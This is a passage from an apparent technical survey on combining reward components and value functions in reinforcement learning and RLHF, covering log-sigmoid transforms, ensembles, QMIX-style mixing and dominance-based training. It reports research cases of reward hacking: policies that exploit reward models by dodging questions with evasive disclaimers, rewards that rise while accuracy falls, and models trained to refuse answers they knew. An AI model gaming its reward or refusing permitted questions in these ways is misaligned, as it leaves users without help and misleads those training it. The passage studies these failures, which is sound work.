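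3. The two expressions match if u(y) = log P(good | y).
4. An answer counts as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The utility is therefore log σ(r − r_ref). Subtracting the reference answer's score removes the free constant, and the sigmoid σ puts every component on the same scale, the probability that the answer is good.

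With several properties, the goal requires the probability that an answer is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

Adding the transformed scores thus corresponds to a logical AND. In terms of the family above, the rule is a product of probabilities.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers. The first has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while the second has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. Each answer's raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to about 4.39, so training on the raw sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so training on the transformed sum with γ = 1 multiplies the first answer's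 probability relative to the second by about 1.8.

The transform also reduces the incentive to improve answers that are already good. If one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. A learned reward model's scores probably don't distinguish two such answers reliably, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify the model's errors.

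The reference determines where this flattening begins. The utility rises almost linearly with the raw score well below the reference and hardly rises well above it. Lowering the reference for one property makes that property easier to satisfy and shifts the training pressure to the others, so references act like weights in a sum. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt as the reference for helpfulness alone.

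The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single answer, and it can fail. Suppose two criteria describe politeness in different words, and 80 percent of judges would call an answer good on both while the rest would call it good on neither. The true chance of passing both is 0.8, but the product is 0.64. The product therefore counts overlapping criteria twice, as a weighted sum does.

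Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, using a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers generated up to 191 answers and kept the top-scoring one. It was ahead even when the policy had moved little from its starting point and had little chance to exploit the reward models, which suggests that the AND effect was responsible. As the policy moved further, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap widened.

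The success criterion was itself a logical AND, so the experiment shows that the rule achieves its stated goal but doesn't show that people share that goal. In tests on helpfulness alone, both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward.

### A threshold with a steeper penalty

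Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom each extra piece of bread adds some utility but less than the last, with an enormous gain from the first crumbs and almost none when bread is plentiful. The researchers' transformation has a threshold τ for an acceptable score, a penalty factor β and a curvature γ:

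T(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log c when γ = 1

They chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1 after searching a small grid of settings. With these values, negative scores count double and a positive score r becomes log(r + 1). They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged.

Suppose one answer scores −3 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.5 for each. Both raw sums are 1. After the transformation the totals are −2 and 0.91, so the safer answer scores higher. But the penalty below the threshold is linear, without the unlimited steepness of the original conditions. The first answer would score higher if its helpfulness rose from 4 to 7. The log-sigmoid transform limits how much helpfulness can compensate for harm, because no transformed score can exceed zero. An answer that matches the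 reference on helpfulness can gain at most 0.69 from becoming more helpful.

The researchers used Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, for the policy and both reward models. They used a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. The baseline was a policy trained on the plain sum. The win rates in the table exclude ties.

| Settings | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
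|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 (chosen) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| β = 1, γ = 1 (no extra penalty) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| β = 2, γ = 0 (no flattening) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The chosen settings made the policy more harmless without making it less helpful. The baseline had learned to exploit the reward models. For example, when asked how to check a surge protector, it said it didn't understand the question, added a smiley face and explained that it was not a doctor.

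Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Without the flattening, the average of the two win rates was almost the same (62.5 percent against 63.5). Flattening without the extra penalty produced a policy that dodged questions. This is hard to explain, since flattening weakens the reward for further gains in harmlessness.

The comparison is also less demanding than the one by Wang and colleagues, who tried nine weightings for their baseline. Here the baseline had equal weights while the transformation had tuned settings, so part of the gain might come from giving harmlessness more weight. The fixed threshold of zero is another possible problem, because the free constant can differ between prompts. Wang and colleagues gave this variation as one likely reason their own test with a fixed reference of zero failed.

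### Groups of people

A minimum can also apply to groups of people who want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a separate reward model for each group and then looked for the policy that maximises the average reward of the worst-off group:

maximise over policies: min over groups u of E[r_u] − β·KL

The order of operations matters. This rule averages each group's reward over all answers and then takes the minimum. A developer who instead scores every answer by its lowest component and trains on the result maximises the average of the minimums. Take answers C, D and E again, but read the two scores as the ratings of two groups of users:

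| Policy | Average of the minimums | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| C half the time, D half the time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always E | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The minimum of the averages favours alternating between the groups, while the average of the minimums favours the compromise. Alternating may be fair when each group gets its way on half of many small matters. It makes little sense for triage and information, where each patient sees only one answer.

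In a small film-review experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model for everyone wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The max–min objective is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the reward model of the worst-off group, which may have the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority needed to supply about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. To fix this, they trained one shared layer on everyone's data and a small final layer for each group, which raised win rates by up to 20 percent over the original method.

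Comparing scores across groups is a problem here too. If each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't ensure that a score of 1 means the same level of satisfaction in every group, so the group with the lowest average score may not be the worst off.

### Copies of one reward model

Researchers also take minimums over an ensemble, a set of reward models trained to measure the same thing. The formula is the same as for components, but the justification is different. A low triage score and a high tone score can both be right, so taking their minimum is a judgment about which matters more. When two copies of a triage model disagree, at least one must be wrong, and taking the minimum protects against the higher score being the wrong one. It also biases the result downward. If five copies have independent, normally distributed errors, their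 minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. This kind of bias also matters for over-refusal.

In *A Unifying Lens*, Hahami and colleagues put the standard ensemble rules in one framework. An imagined adversary changes the probabilities of the possible scores to minimize the expected reward plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The resulting worst-case value is the soft minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

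With other distributions, the variance penalty can be too harsh. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With β = 0.05, the penalised score is −0.8, far below the lowest score any model gave. The exact soft minimum is 0.08.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and the results looked encouraging. They used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in random seed, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles improved final quality by about 75 percent over single reward models. With the noisy labels, quality eventually declined from over-optimisation under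 the ensemble mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less favourable results for the minimum with human preference data. They first adjusted for the models' different free constants by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's zero towards the middle of the pair. The minimum was still generally no better than the mean.

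The choice of models in the ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining them. On a summarisation task, when a single reward model picked the best of many candidates, its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 percent with the mean of five reward models built on the same pretrained network, and to 90 percent with five built on separately pretrained networks.

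All the ensemble members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50 percent, compared with roughly 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model scored these changes as improvements, and a minimum can only help if at least one member doesn't make the same error.

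Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic for averages. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.67 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error all the judges share, because the same scores would arise if the answer really were that good. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check.

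Using different model families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* extends the ensemble minimum to training without a separate reward model, but other recent experiments suggest that diversity is still the limiting factor.

That 2026 method first subtracts each model's average score on held-out answers to the same prompt, so that the models' scores are comparable when it takes the minimum.

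*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training on maths problems with the average verdict of four models from different developers as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Judges can also share a bias against correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". At high thresholds, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges did not help. After training with it, the two models refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they had known. A minimum over the same five verdicts accepts an answer only if every judge does, so at the same thresholds it would reject every answer that the majority rejects,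 and possibly more.

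## Monotonic mixing: what it guarantees and what it cannot express

The combining rules so far are all monotonic, meaning that raising a component's score never lowers the total. They include a weighted sum with positive weights, a minimum, a product of positive scores and the log-sigmoid transform. A developer can also train a neural network to find a monotonic function instead of choosing one by hand. The best-known method comes from research on teams of agents, where it is fairly easy to see what monotonicity guarantees and what it rules out.

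### One team value from several agents

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) studies teams of agents that train together but act separately. During training in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the whole situation. Afterwards, each agent observes only its own surroundings and has to act without consulting the others. Because the team earns a single reward, it is natural to learn a team value, Q_tot, for each joint action (one action per agent). But ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and an individual agent can't work out what to do from the values of joint actions alone.

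QMIX gives each agent i its own value function Qᵢ and computes the team value with a mixing function f:

Q_tot(u₁, …, uₙ) = f(Q₁(u₁), …, Qₙ(uₙ))

where uᵢ is agent i's action. Separate choices work if the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the individual-global-max condition:

argmax Q_tot = (argmax Q₁, …, argmax Qₙ)

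Here argmax means the action with the highest value. The condition holds if f never decreases when any of its inputs increases, so that ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent. From any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action with the highest Q₁ raises the first input to f or leaves it the same, and the other inputs don't change, so Q_tot can't fall. The same holds as each remaining agent switches to its own best action, so Q_tot ends at least as high as it started. Since this is true from any starting point, no joint action has a higher team value than the one the agents choose separately, though some may tie with it. Ten agents with ten actions each therefore need to compare only 100 values.

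QMIX has three kinds of network:

1. Each agent has an **agent network**, which reads the agent's observations and past actions and outputs a value for every action the agent could take.
2. The **mixing network** takes the values of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot. Its weights can't be negative, which makes it monotonic, but its biases can have either sign. With enough units, a network like this can approximate any monotonic function.
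3. The **hypernetworks** read the full state of the environment and output the weights of the mixing network. Each one ends by taking absolute values, so the weights are never negative.

Training adjusts all three together so that Q_tot approaches the reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next state. After training, the agents need only their own networks.

The state goes through the hypernetworks because the individual-global-max condition restricts only how Q_tot depends on the agents' values. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the non-negative weights would force the team value to rise with every state variable, including the enemy's health. With hypernetworks, the team value can rise or fall with any state variable, and an agent's value can have more weight in one state than in another.

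QMIX can represent team values that a sum can't. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. They receive 8 if both choose B, 1 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose A. A sum of individual values can match these payoffs only if those for (A, A) and (B, B) have the same total as those for (A, B) and (B, A), but the totals are 8 and 2. The sum with the smallest squared error gives (B, B) a value of 6.5. The first agent could choose either this game or one that always gave a reward of 7. Agents trained with a sum learned a value of 6.51 for (B, B), so they chose the game with the constant reward. QMIX learned all four payoffs correctly, and its agents received the reward of 8.

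QMIX also had the highest average win rate in the researchers' tests on 14 combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) later applied the same construction to teams of language-model agents.

### Two drugs that interact

Suppose two doctors are treating one patient and each controls one drug. Either drug helps on its own, but the two interact badly:

| | No drug 2 | Drug 2 |
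|---|---|---|
| No drug 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug 1 | 1 | −1 |

No monotonic mixing function can reproduce this table, whatever values the doctors assign to their own actions. The first doctor either values giving drug 1 at least as much as withholding it, or values it less.

- If it is at least as high, giving drug 1 can never lower the team value. But when the patient is already getting drug 2, it lowers the value from 1 to −1.
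- If it is lower, giving drug 1 can never raise the team value. But when the patient isn't getting drug 2, it raises the value from 0 to 1.

Both cases contradict the table because the best choice for one doctor depends on what the other is doing at the same moment. A sum couldn't represent the choice of wine with fish or steak for the same reason. Rashid and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that QMIX can't represent any team value with this kind of dependence.

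QMIX can still approximate the table. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the monotonic fit with the smallest squared error assigns −1 to giving both drugs and 2/3 to each of the other three combinations. This fit requires each doctor to value withholding their drug more highly than giving it. Both doctors therefore withhold, an outcome worth 0, although either drug alone would have been worth 1.

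### A game that QMIX gets wrong

Son and colleagues tested QMIX on a game with three actions for each of two agents:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The agents acted at random for 20,000 steps, so the training data covered every joint action. QMIX learned a value of about −8 for each of the five joint actions that involve A, and about 0 for the other four. One agent then chose B and the other chose C, which earned 0 instead of 8.

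In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) blamed QMIX's wrong choice on the equal weight it gives to errors on all joint actions. A monotonic function that ranks A first for both agents has to value (A, B) at least as highly as (B, B), although their true values are −12 and 0. Ranking the best joint action first therefore makes many other values wrong. The paper incorrectly presents this table as a case in which even the closest monotonic fit picks the wrong action. A fit with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has a total squared error of 288, while the values QMIX learned have an error of about 320. So training missed a closer fit that picks the right action. One likely reason is that A earns −5.3 on average with a partner who acts at random, compared with −4 for B or C, so the agents may learn early on to rank it last.

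The argument does hold for the harder version of the game in *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), where (B, B) and (C, C) each give a reward of 6. The best monotonic fit has an error of 486 if it ranks A first and 344 if it ranks A last, so even perfect training would lead to a reward of 6 when 8 was available.

### Three ways to loosen the constraint

**QTRAN** keeps the sum of individual values but no longer requires it to match the true team value everywhere. A separate, unrestricted network learns the true value. The sum must equal that value for the joint action the agents choose and be at least as high for all others (after a correction for what the agents can't observe). In the first game, the sum was 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B), whose true value is −12. This overestimate is harmless because the agents still choose (A, A).

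However, QTRAN enforces these conditions only through penalties in its training loss, so they hold approximately. QTRAN solved the small matrix games but did worst of the methods that Wang, Ren and colleagues compared on 17 StarCraft tasks. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies the individual-global-max condition, but not that it can represent every team value that does.

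Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing function but changes how much each error counts. In one version, an error on the best joint action has weight 1 and all other errors have a smaller weight α. With α = 0.1 in the harder game, the best fit that ranks A first has a weighted error of 48.6, while any fit that ranks A last has at least 114. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough α always leads to the right choice.

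These weights depend on knowing the best joint action, which is what the method is trying to find, so in practice Weighted QMIX relies on an approximation and on an extra, unrestricted value network. The extra network can hurt performance. On one StarCraft map, plain QMIX with a long exploration phase won some games, while Weighted QMIX won none until the researchers changed the extra network's design.

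**QPLEX** describes each action by its advantage, meaning how far its value falls short of the agent's best action. The best action has an advantage of 0 and the rest are negative. The team value is

Q_tot = V + λ₁A₁ + … + λₙAₙ

where V is the value of the best joint action, Aᵢ is agent i's advantage and the weights λᵢ are positive. Because no advantage is above 0, the team value is highest when every agent takes its own best action, whatever the weights are. The weights can therefore depend on the whole joint action. In the first game, suppose B and C have an advantage of −1 for each agent. A weight of 20 on the agent that deviates gives (A, B) a value of 8 − 20 = −12, and weights of 4 and 4 give (B, B) a value of 8 − 8 = 0. Both are exactly right.

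Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies the individual-global-max condition. Its median win rate, averaged over all 17 StarCraft tasks, was at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. But training may not find a function that QPLEX can represent. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, QPLEX failed to solve a hunting task in which two agents have to catch prey together and the team loses 2 points if one tries alone.

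### Why training still settles on the wrong action

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These methods use the agents' current choice in the training loss, for example to decide which errors get full weight. The current choice therefore affects the next fit, which determines the next choice. A joint action is a stable point if choosing it leads to a fit under which the agents choose it again.

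Tao and colleagues found a different problem in each method. In the practical version of Weighted QMIX, sometimes no value of α makes the best joint action a stable point. QPLEX can have stable points at worse actions, so the result depends on where training starts. In ResQ, a 2022 method that adds a correction to a monotonic function, the best action is the only stable point, but training can still drift away from it.

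Their own method runs in rounds. Suppose we change the game above so that the payoffs are 3 for (B, B) and 5 for (C, C), and the first round settles on (C, C). The method then subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. Only (A, A) still has a positive payoff, of 3, and a monotonic function can fit the new table exactly, so the second round picks (A, A).

The researchers also ran the hunting task with eight agents and penalties of 0, 2 and 5 for a solo attempt. All the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, agents trained with the earlier methods stopped trying to catch prey and earned about zero, although Weighted QMIX still did reasonably well with a penalty of 2. The multi-round method did best with a penalty of 5. Son and colleagues had seen teams of four, trained with a sum or with QMIX, learn to run away from the prey in a smaller version of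 the task. Hunting together was still the most rewarding policy in these tasks, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why agents avoided it; the fit also makes inaction look better than it is, as it did with the two drugs.

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the monotonicity constraint and let the mixing weights have either sign. They present a theorem that, when agents mostly take the actions they currently value most during training, a perfect fit that violates the individual-global-max condition is an unstable saddle point, so training moves away from it. This can't be right as stated, because the loss in the theorem is a weighted average of squared errors, which is never negative. A perfect fit has zero loss, so it is a minimum and can't be a saddle point.

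The experiments are better evidence. In a version of the first game with a payoff of 12 instead of 8, unconstrained mixing learned every payoff and chose (A, A), while QMIX chose a joint action worth 0. Unconstrained mixing also beat QMIX on several StarCraft and football tasks. But on those tasks it also used a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different training target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the constraint.

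### From agents to criteria

QMIX's design carries over to rewards if we replace the agents' values with component scores and the state with the prompt. The prompt then sets the weights, which are all non-negative, so the reward never falls when a component improves. In the medical example, a fixed rule had to pick the same answer for both patients. A prompt-dependent mixing function can give triage a large weight for the patient with chest pain and a small one for the patient with a cold, so that it picks answer B for the first patient and answer A for the second.

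The guarantee about separate choices doesn't apply to criteria. In a team, each agent controls its own action, so the agents can always combine their individual best actions. Criteria don't choose actions. Instead, a single policy writes one answer, which is scored on every criterion. In the example, B has the best triage and A has the best information and tone, but there may be no answer that has all three.

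Monotonic mixing respects Pareto dominance. If one answer scores at least as high as another on every component, a monotonic rule can't give it a lower total. The rule can give both the same total, as a minimum does when their lowest scores are equal. A strictly increasing rule, such as a sum with positive weights, always gives the first answer a higher total if it also scores higher on at least one component.

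Monotonicity settles nothing about trade-offs. For any answer that no other answer dominates or exactly matches, there is a monotonic rule that ranks it first. If the answer has scores a₁, …, aₙ, one such rule is

f(x) = min(x₁ − a₁, …, xₙ − aₙ)

The chosen answer gets 0. All other answers score lower than it on at least one component, so they get negative totals. Putting A's scores in the formula gives A 0 and B −0.3, while putting B's scores in gives B 0 and A −0.5. A developer who knows only that a rule is monotonic therefore can't tell which of the two it ranks higher.

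The two-drug problem can also occur in a rubric. Suppose one criterion rewards recommending drug 1 and another rewards recommending drug 2. Every monotonic rule scores an answer that recommends both at least as high as an answer that recommends one, even if the combination is dangerous. The problem disappears if the developer adds a third criterion, "does not combine the two drugs". With weights of 1, 1 and 3, and 3 subtracted from the total, a plain sum gives 1 for either drug alone, −1 for both and 0 for neither, as in the table. So a developer can sometimes fix an interaction by adding a component, without a more flexible mixing function. The developer can also make some criteria depend on others.

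### Training on dominance alone

If dominance is all that monotonic rules agree on, a developer could train on dominance and leave every other comparison open. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, do this with a method called POLPO (partial-order likelihood policy optimisation). It applies to tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as tests of a computer program. They illustrate it with three programs and three tests:

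| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Program 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| Program 3 | pass | fail | fail |

An all-pass reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. All three programs get 0, so their advantages in GRPO are zero and they provide no training signal. When each test result is 0 or 1, this reward equals both the product and the minimum of the results, and it is sparse whenever programs rarely pass every test.

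A pass-rate reward gives the programs 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.4, −0.7 and −0.7. Training then discourages program 2 as strongly as program 3, even though program 2 is the only one that passes the third test.

Program 1 dominates program 3, and neither of them can be compared with program 2. POLPO uses only that one comparison:

1. Each program gets a score s = β · log(π/π_ref), where π is its probability under the current policy, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference policy and β is a constant.
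2. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings, turns the scores into a probability for each ranking. It fills the places from the top down, choosing among the remaining programs with probabilities proportional to e^s.
3. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that respect every dominance relation in the group.
4. Training changes the policy to raise this total.

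Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3. Their probabilities add up to

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for programs 1 and 3. Program 2's score cancels out, so this group neither raises nor lowers it.

Dominance also avoids the scale problems of sums and minimums. It depends only on the order of the scores within each component, so adding a constant to one component or changing its unit does not affect it.

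### The FizzBuzz experiment

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a version of the programming exercise FizzBuzz. For each number from 1 to 60, a program has to print "Fizz" for multiples of one divisor, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both and the number itself otherwise. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. There are about 5.5 million possible programs, and when the task's divisors are 3 and 5, only two are correct. Both check for multiples of 15 first. Each of the 60 numbers is a separate pass-or-fail check.

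The researchers counted how many programs each method had to sample before the policy had a 90 percent chance of writing a correct one. They used three pairs of divisors and five training runs per pair, with a limit of 512,000 programs.

| Method | Runs that reached 90 percent: 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
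| POLPO | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. A variant that used the same likelihood formula but ranked programs by pass rate needed more samples for the first two pairs and failed in two of the five runs with the pair 3 and 11. This suggests that the dominance comparisons contributed to the result.

After 153,600 programs, the pass-rate policy for 3 and 11 produced programs that passed 98.07 percent of the checks on average. But they had only a 0.03 percent chance of passing the check for 33, the one number up to 60 where the two rules overlap. With POLPO, the chance was 99.28 percent.

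This is probably because fixing the error takes more than one change. A program that checks for multiples of 3 and then for multiples of 11 can get every number right except 33, for which it prints "Fizz". To fix this, the first branch has to become a check for 33. If the policy makes that change before it has moved the check for 3 to another branch, the program passes on 33 but fails on the other 19 multiples of 3, so its pass rate is much lower. But neither program dominates the other, because each passes a check that the other fails, so POLPO doesn't penalise the intermediate step.

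### Results with language models

Yamashita and colleagues then trained language models to write code. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model's program passed every test. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and the APPS problems are from the introductory level of APPS. The MBPP figures are averages over three training runs, while the APPS figures come from a single run. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. "Dominance, pairwise" trains on each dominance relation separately, without the formula for whole rankings.

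| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.00 | 62.40 | 20.50 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.47 | 66.53 | 23.60 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.47 | 66.60 | 23.30 |
| GDPO | 36.47 | 66.60 | 23.40 |
| Dominance, pairwise | 39.73 | 66.27 | 21.70 |
| POLPO | 44.73 | 67.93 | 25.90 |

POLPO came first in every column, but its lead is much smaller than in the FizzBuzz task. With the 4B model, it is 1.3 points ahead of the pass-rate reward, with standard deviations across runs of 0.8 and 0.5 points. The researchers also trained on one set of coding problems and tested on others. On the stricter version of HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, POLPO scored 72.56 percent and GRPO scored 70.73 percent with either reward, a difference of three problems in a single training run.

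Separate normalisation can do harm even when the scores don't come from a noisy judge. On the smaller model, GDPO did 6 points worse than the plain pass rate, even though the tests are programmatic checks with little noise.

On IFM5, a test of instructions with one to five constraints, POLPO satisfied every constraint for 61.3 percent of prompts, compared with 57.1 percent for the pass-rate reward. Pairwise training on dominance reached 61.0 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from the dominance comparisons. The whole-ranking formula mattered more for code, where pairwise training did worse than both GRPO rewards.

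A test that combined maths problems with formatting constraints shows what dominance leaves open. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the results were:

| Method | All constraints met | Correct maths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass | 55.7% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, pass rate | 76.0% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| POLPO | 81.4% | 26.9% | 21.4% |

POLPO gave the most answers that were right in both respects, but it solved fewer maths problems than the model trained on the all-pass reward. A user who cares mainly about correct maths would prefer the all-pass model, and POLPO's objective doesn't account for that preference.

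### When dominance is rare

POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no answer dominates another, which Yamashita and colleagues name as its main limitation. The problem grows with the number of checks. If every check were an independent coin flip, one answer would dominate the other in 59 percent of pairs with 3 checks, 11 percent with 10 and 0.6 percent with 20. Real checks often pass or fail together, which makes dominance more common. In FizzBuzz, for example, one wrong branch causes failures on many numbers at once, so POLPO could learn even with 60 checks.

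A rubric of 20 varied criteria scored by a judge model would be harder. If the scores are continuous, noise can reverse the order on a single criterion, which is enough to hide a real dominance relation. The POLPO experiments all used exact pass-or-fail checks, so they provide little evidence about noisy scores.

POLPO also can't learn from the medical answers A and B, because neither dominates the other. Training on this pair alone would leave the policy as likely as before to send A to the patient with chest pain. Favouring B requires a judgement about how much triage matters for that patient, which dominance can't provide.

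## Adding value functions that were learned separately

The rules so far combine scores for finished answers. Value functions predict future reward, and their sum can be wrong even when a plain sum of the rewards is what people want. For example, the delivery robot has separate value functions for parcels, battery use and collisions. Their sum is correct if they all predict the results of the same policy, but it can be badly wrong if each predicts the results of the policy that is best for its own reward.

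*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) sets out the basic design. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-function. It reports a value for every available action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. These values carry more information than a recommendation would. Suppose the parcel component rates turning left at 10 and turning right at 9, while the battery component rates them at −5 and −1. The arbitrator picks right, with a total of 8 against 5 for left, even though left is better for parcels alone.

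QMIX also combines several value functions, but it trains them together on a single team reward, whereas in Q-decomposition each one learns from its own reward.

### Values under one policy

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of component rewards, and let Qᵢ^π(s, a) be the expected discounted total of component i's reward after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

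Q^π(s, a) = w₁Q₁^π(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ^π(s, a)

The identity holds for any policy, and the components don't have to be independent. They only need to share the same policy and discount factor. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that, because the weights aren't part of the component values, a developer can evaluate the current policy under new weights without retraining. However, the best policy for the new weights may be different, with different component values.

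The identity is specific to sums. It fails for a minimum because the average of the minimums can differ from the minimum of the averages, as it did for the two groups of users.

### Optimal values

Now let Qᵢ* be the value of an action when the best possible policy for component i makes all later choices. Let π* be the best policy for the combined reward. By the identity above, the true optimal value is the weighted sum of the components' values under π*. No policy can earn more of component i's reward than the policy that is best for it, so with non-negative weights

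Q*(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ^π*(s, a) ≤ Σ wᵢQᵢ*(s, a)

The sum of the optimal values is therefore never too low, but it can be too high. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the same bound from what happens at a single choice:

Σ wᵢ · max over a of Qᵢ(a) ≥ max over a of Σ wᵢQᵢ(a)

If one component's values for two actions are 1 and 0 and another's are 0 and 1, the sum of the maximums is 2 and the maximum of the sum is 1. The sum of the maximums is larger because it uses a different action for each component, but the agent can take only one.

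The two sides are equal when a single policy is best for every component, or when no choices follow the current one. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that adding optimal Q-functions is exact for a one-step task and inexact for longer ones.

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) bounds the error from averaging two optimal Q-functions when agents earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. The average overestimates the true value by at most the divergence between the two components' best policies, added up over future steps in the worst case. Policies that spread their probability over more actions overlap more, so the error shrinks.

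The overestimate is harmful because it varies between actions, and it is largest for those that keep incompatible options open.

### An agent that waits for ever

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel to the left door, deliver one to the right door, or wait. Either delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the robot's shift. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much.

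| Action | Left component | Right component | Sum | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
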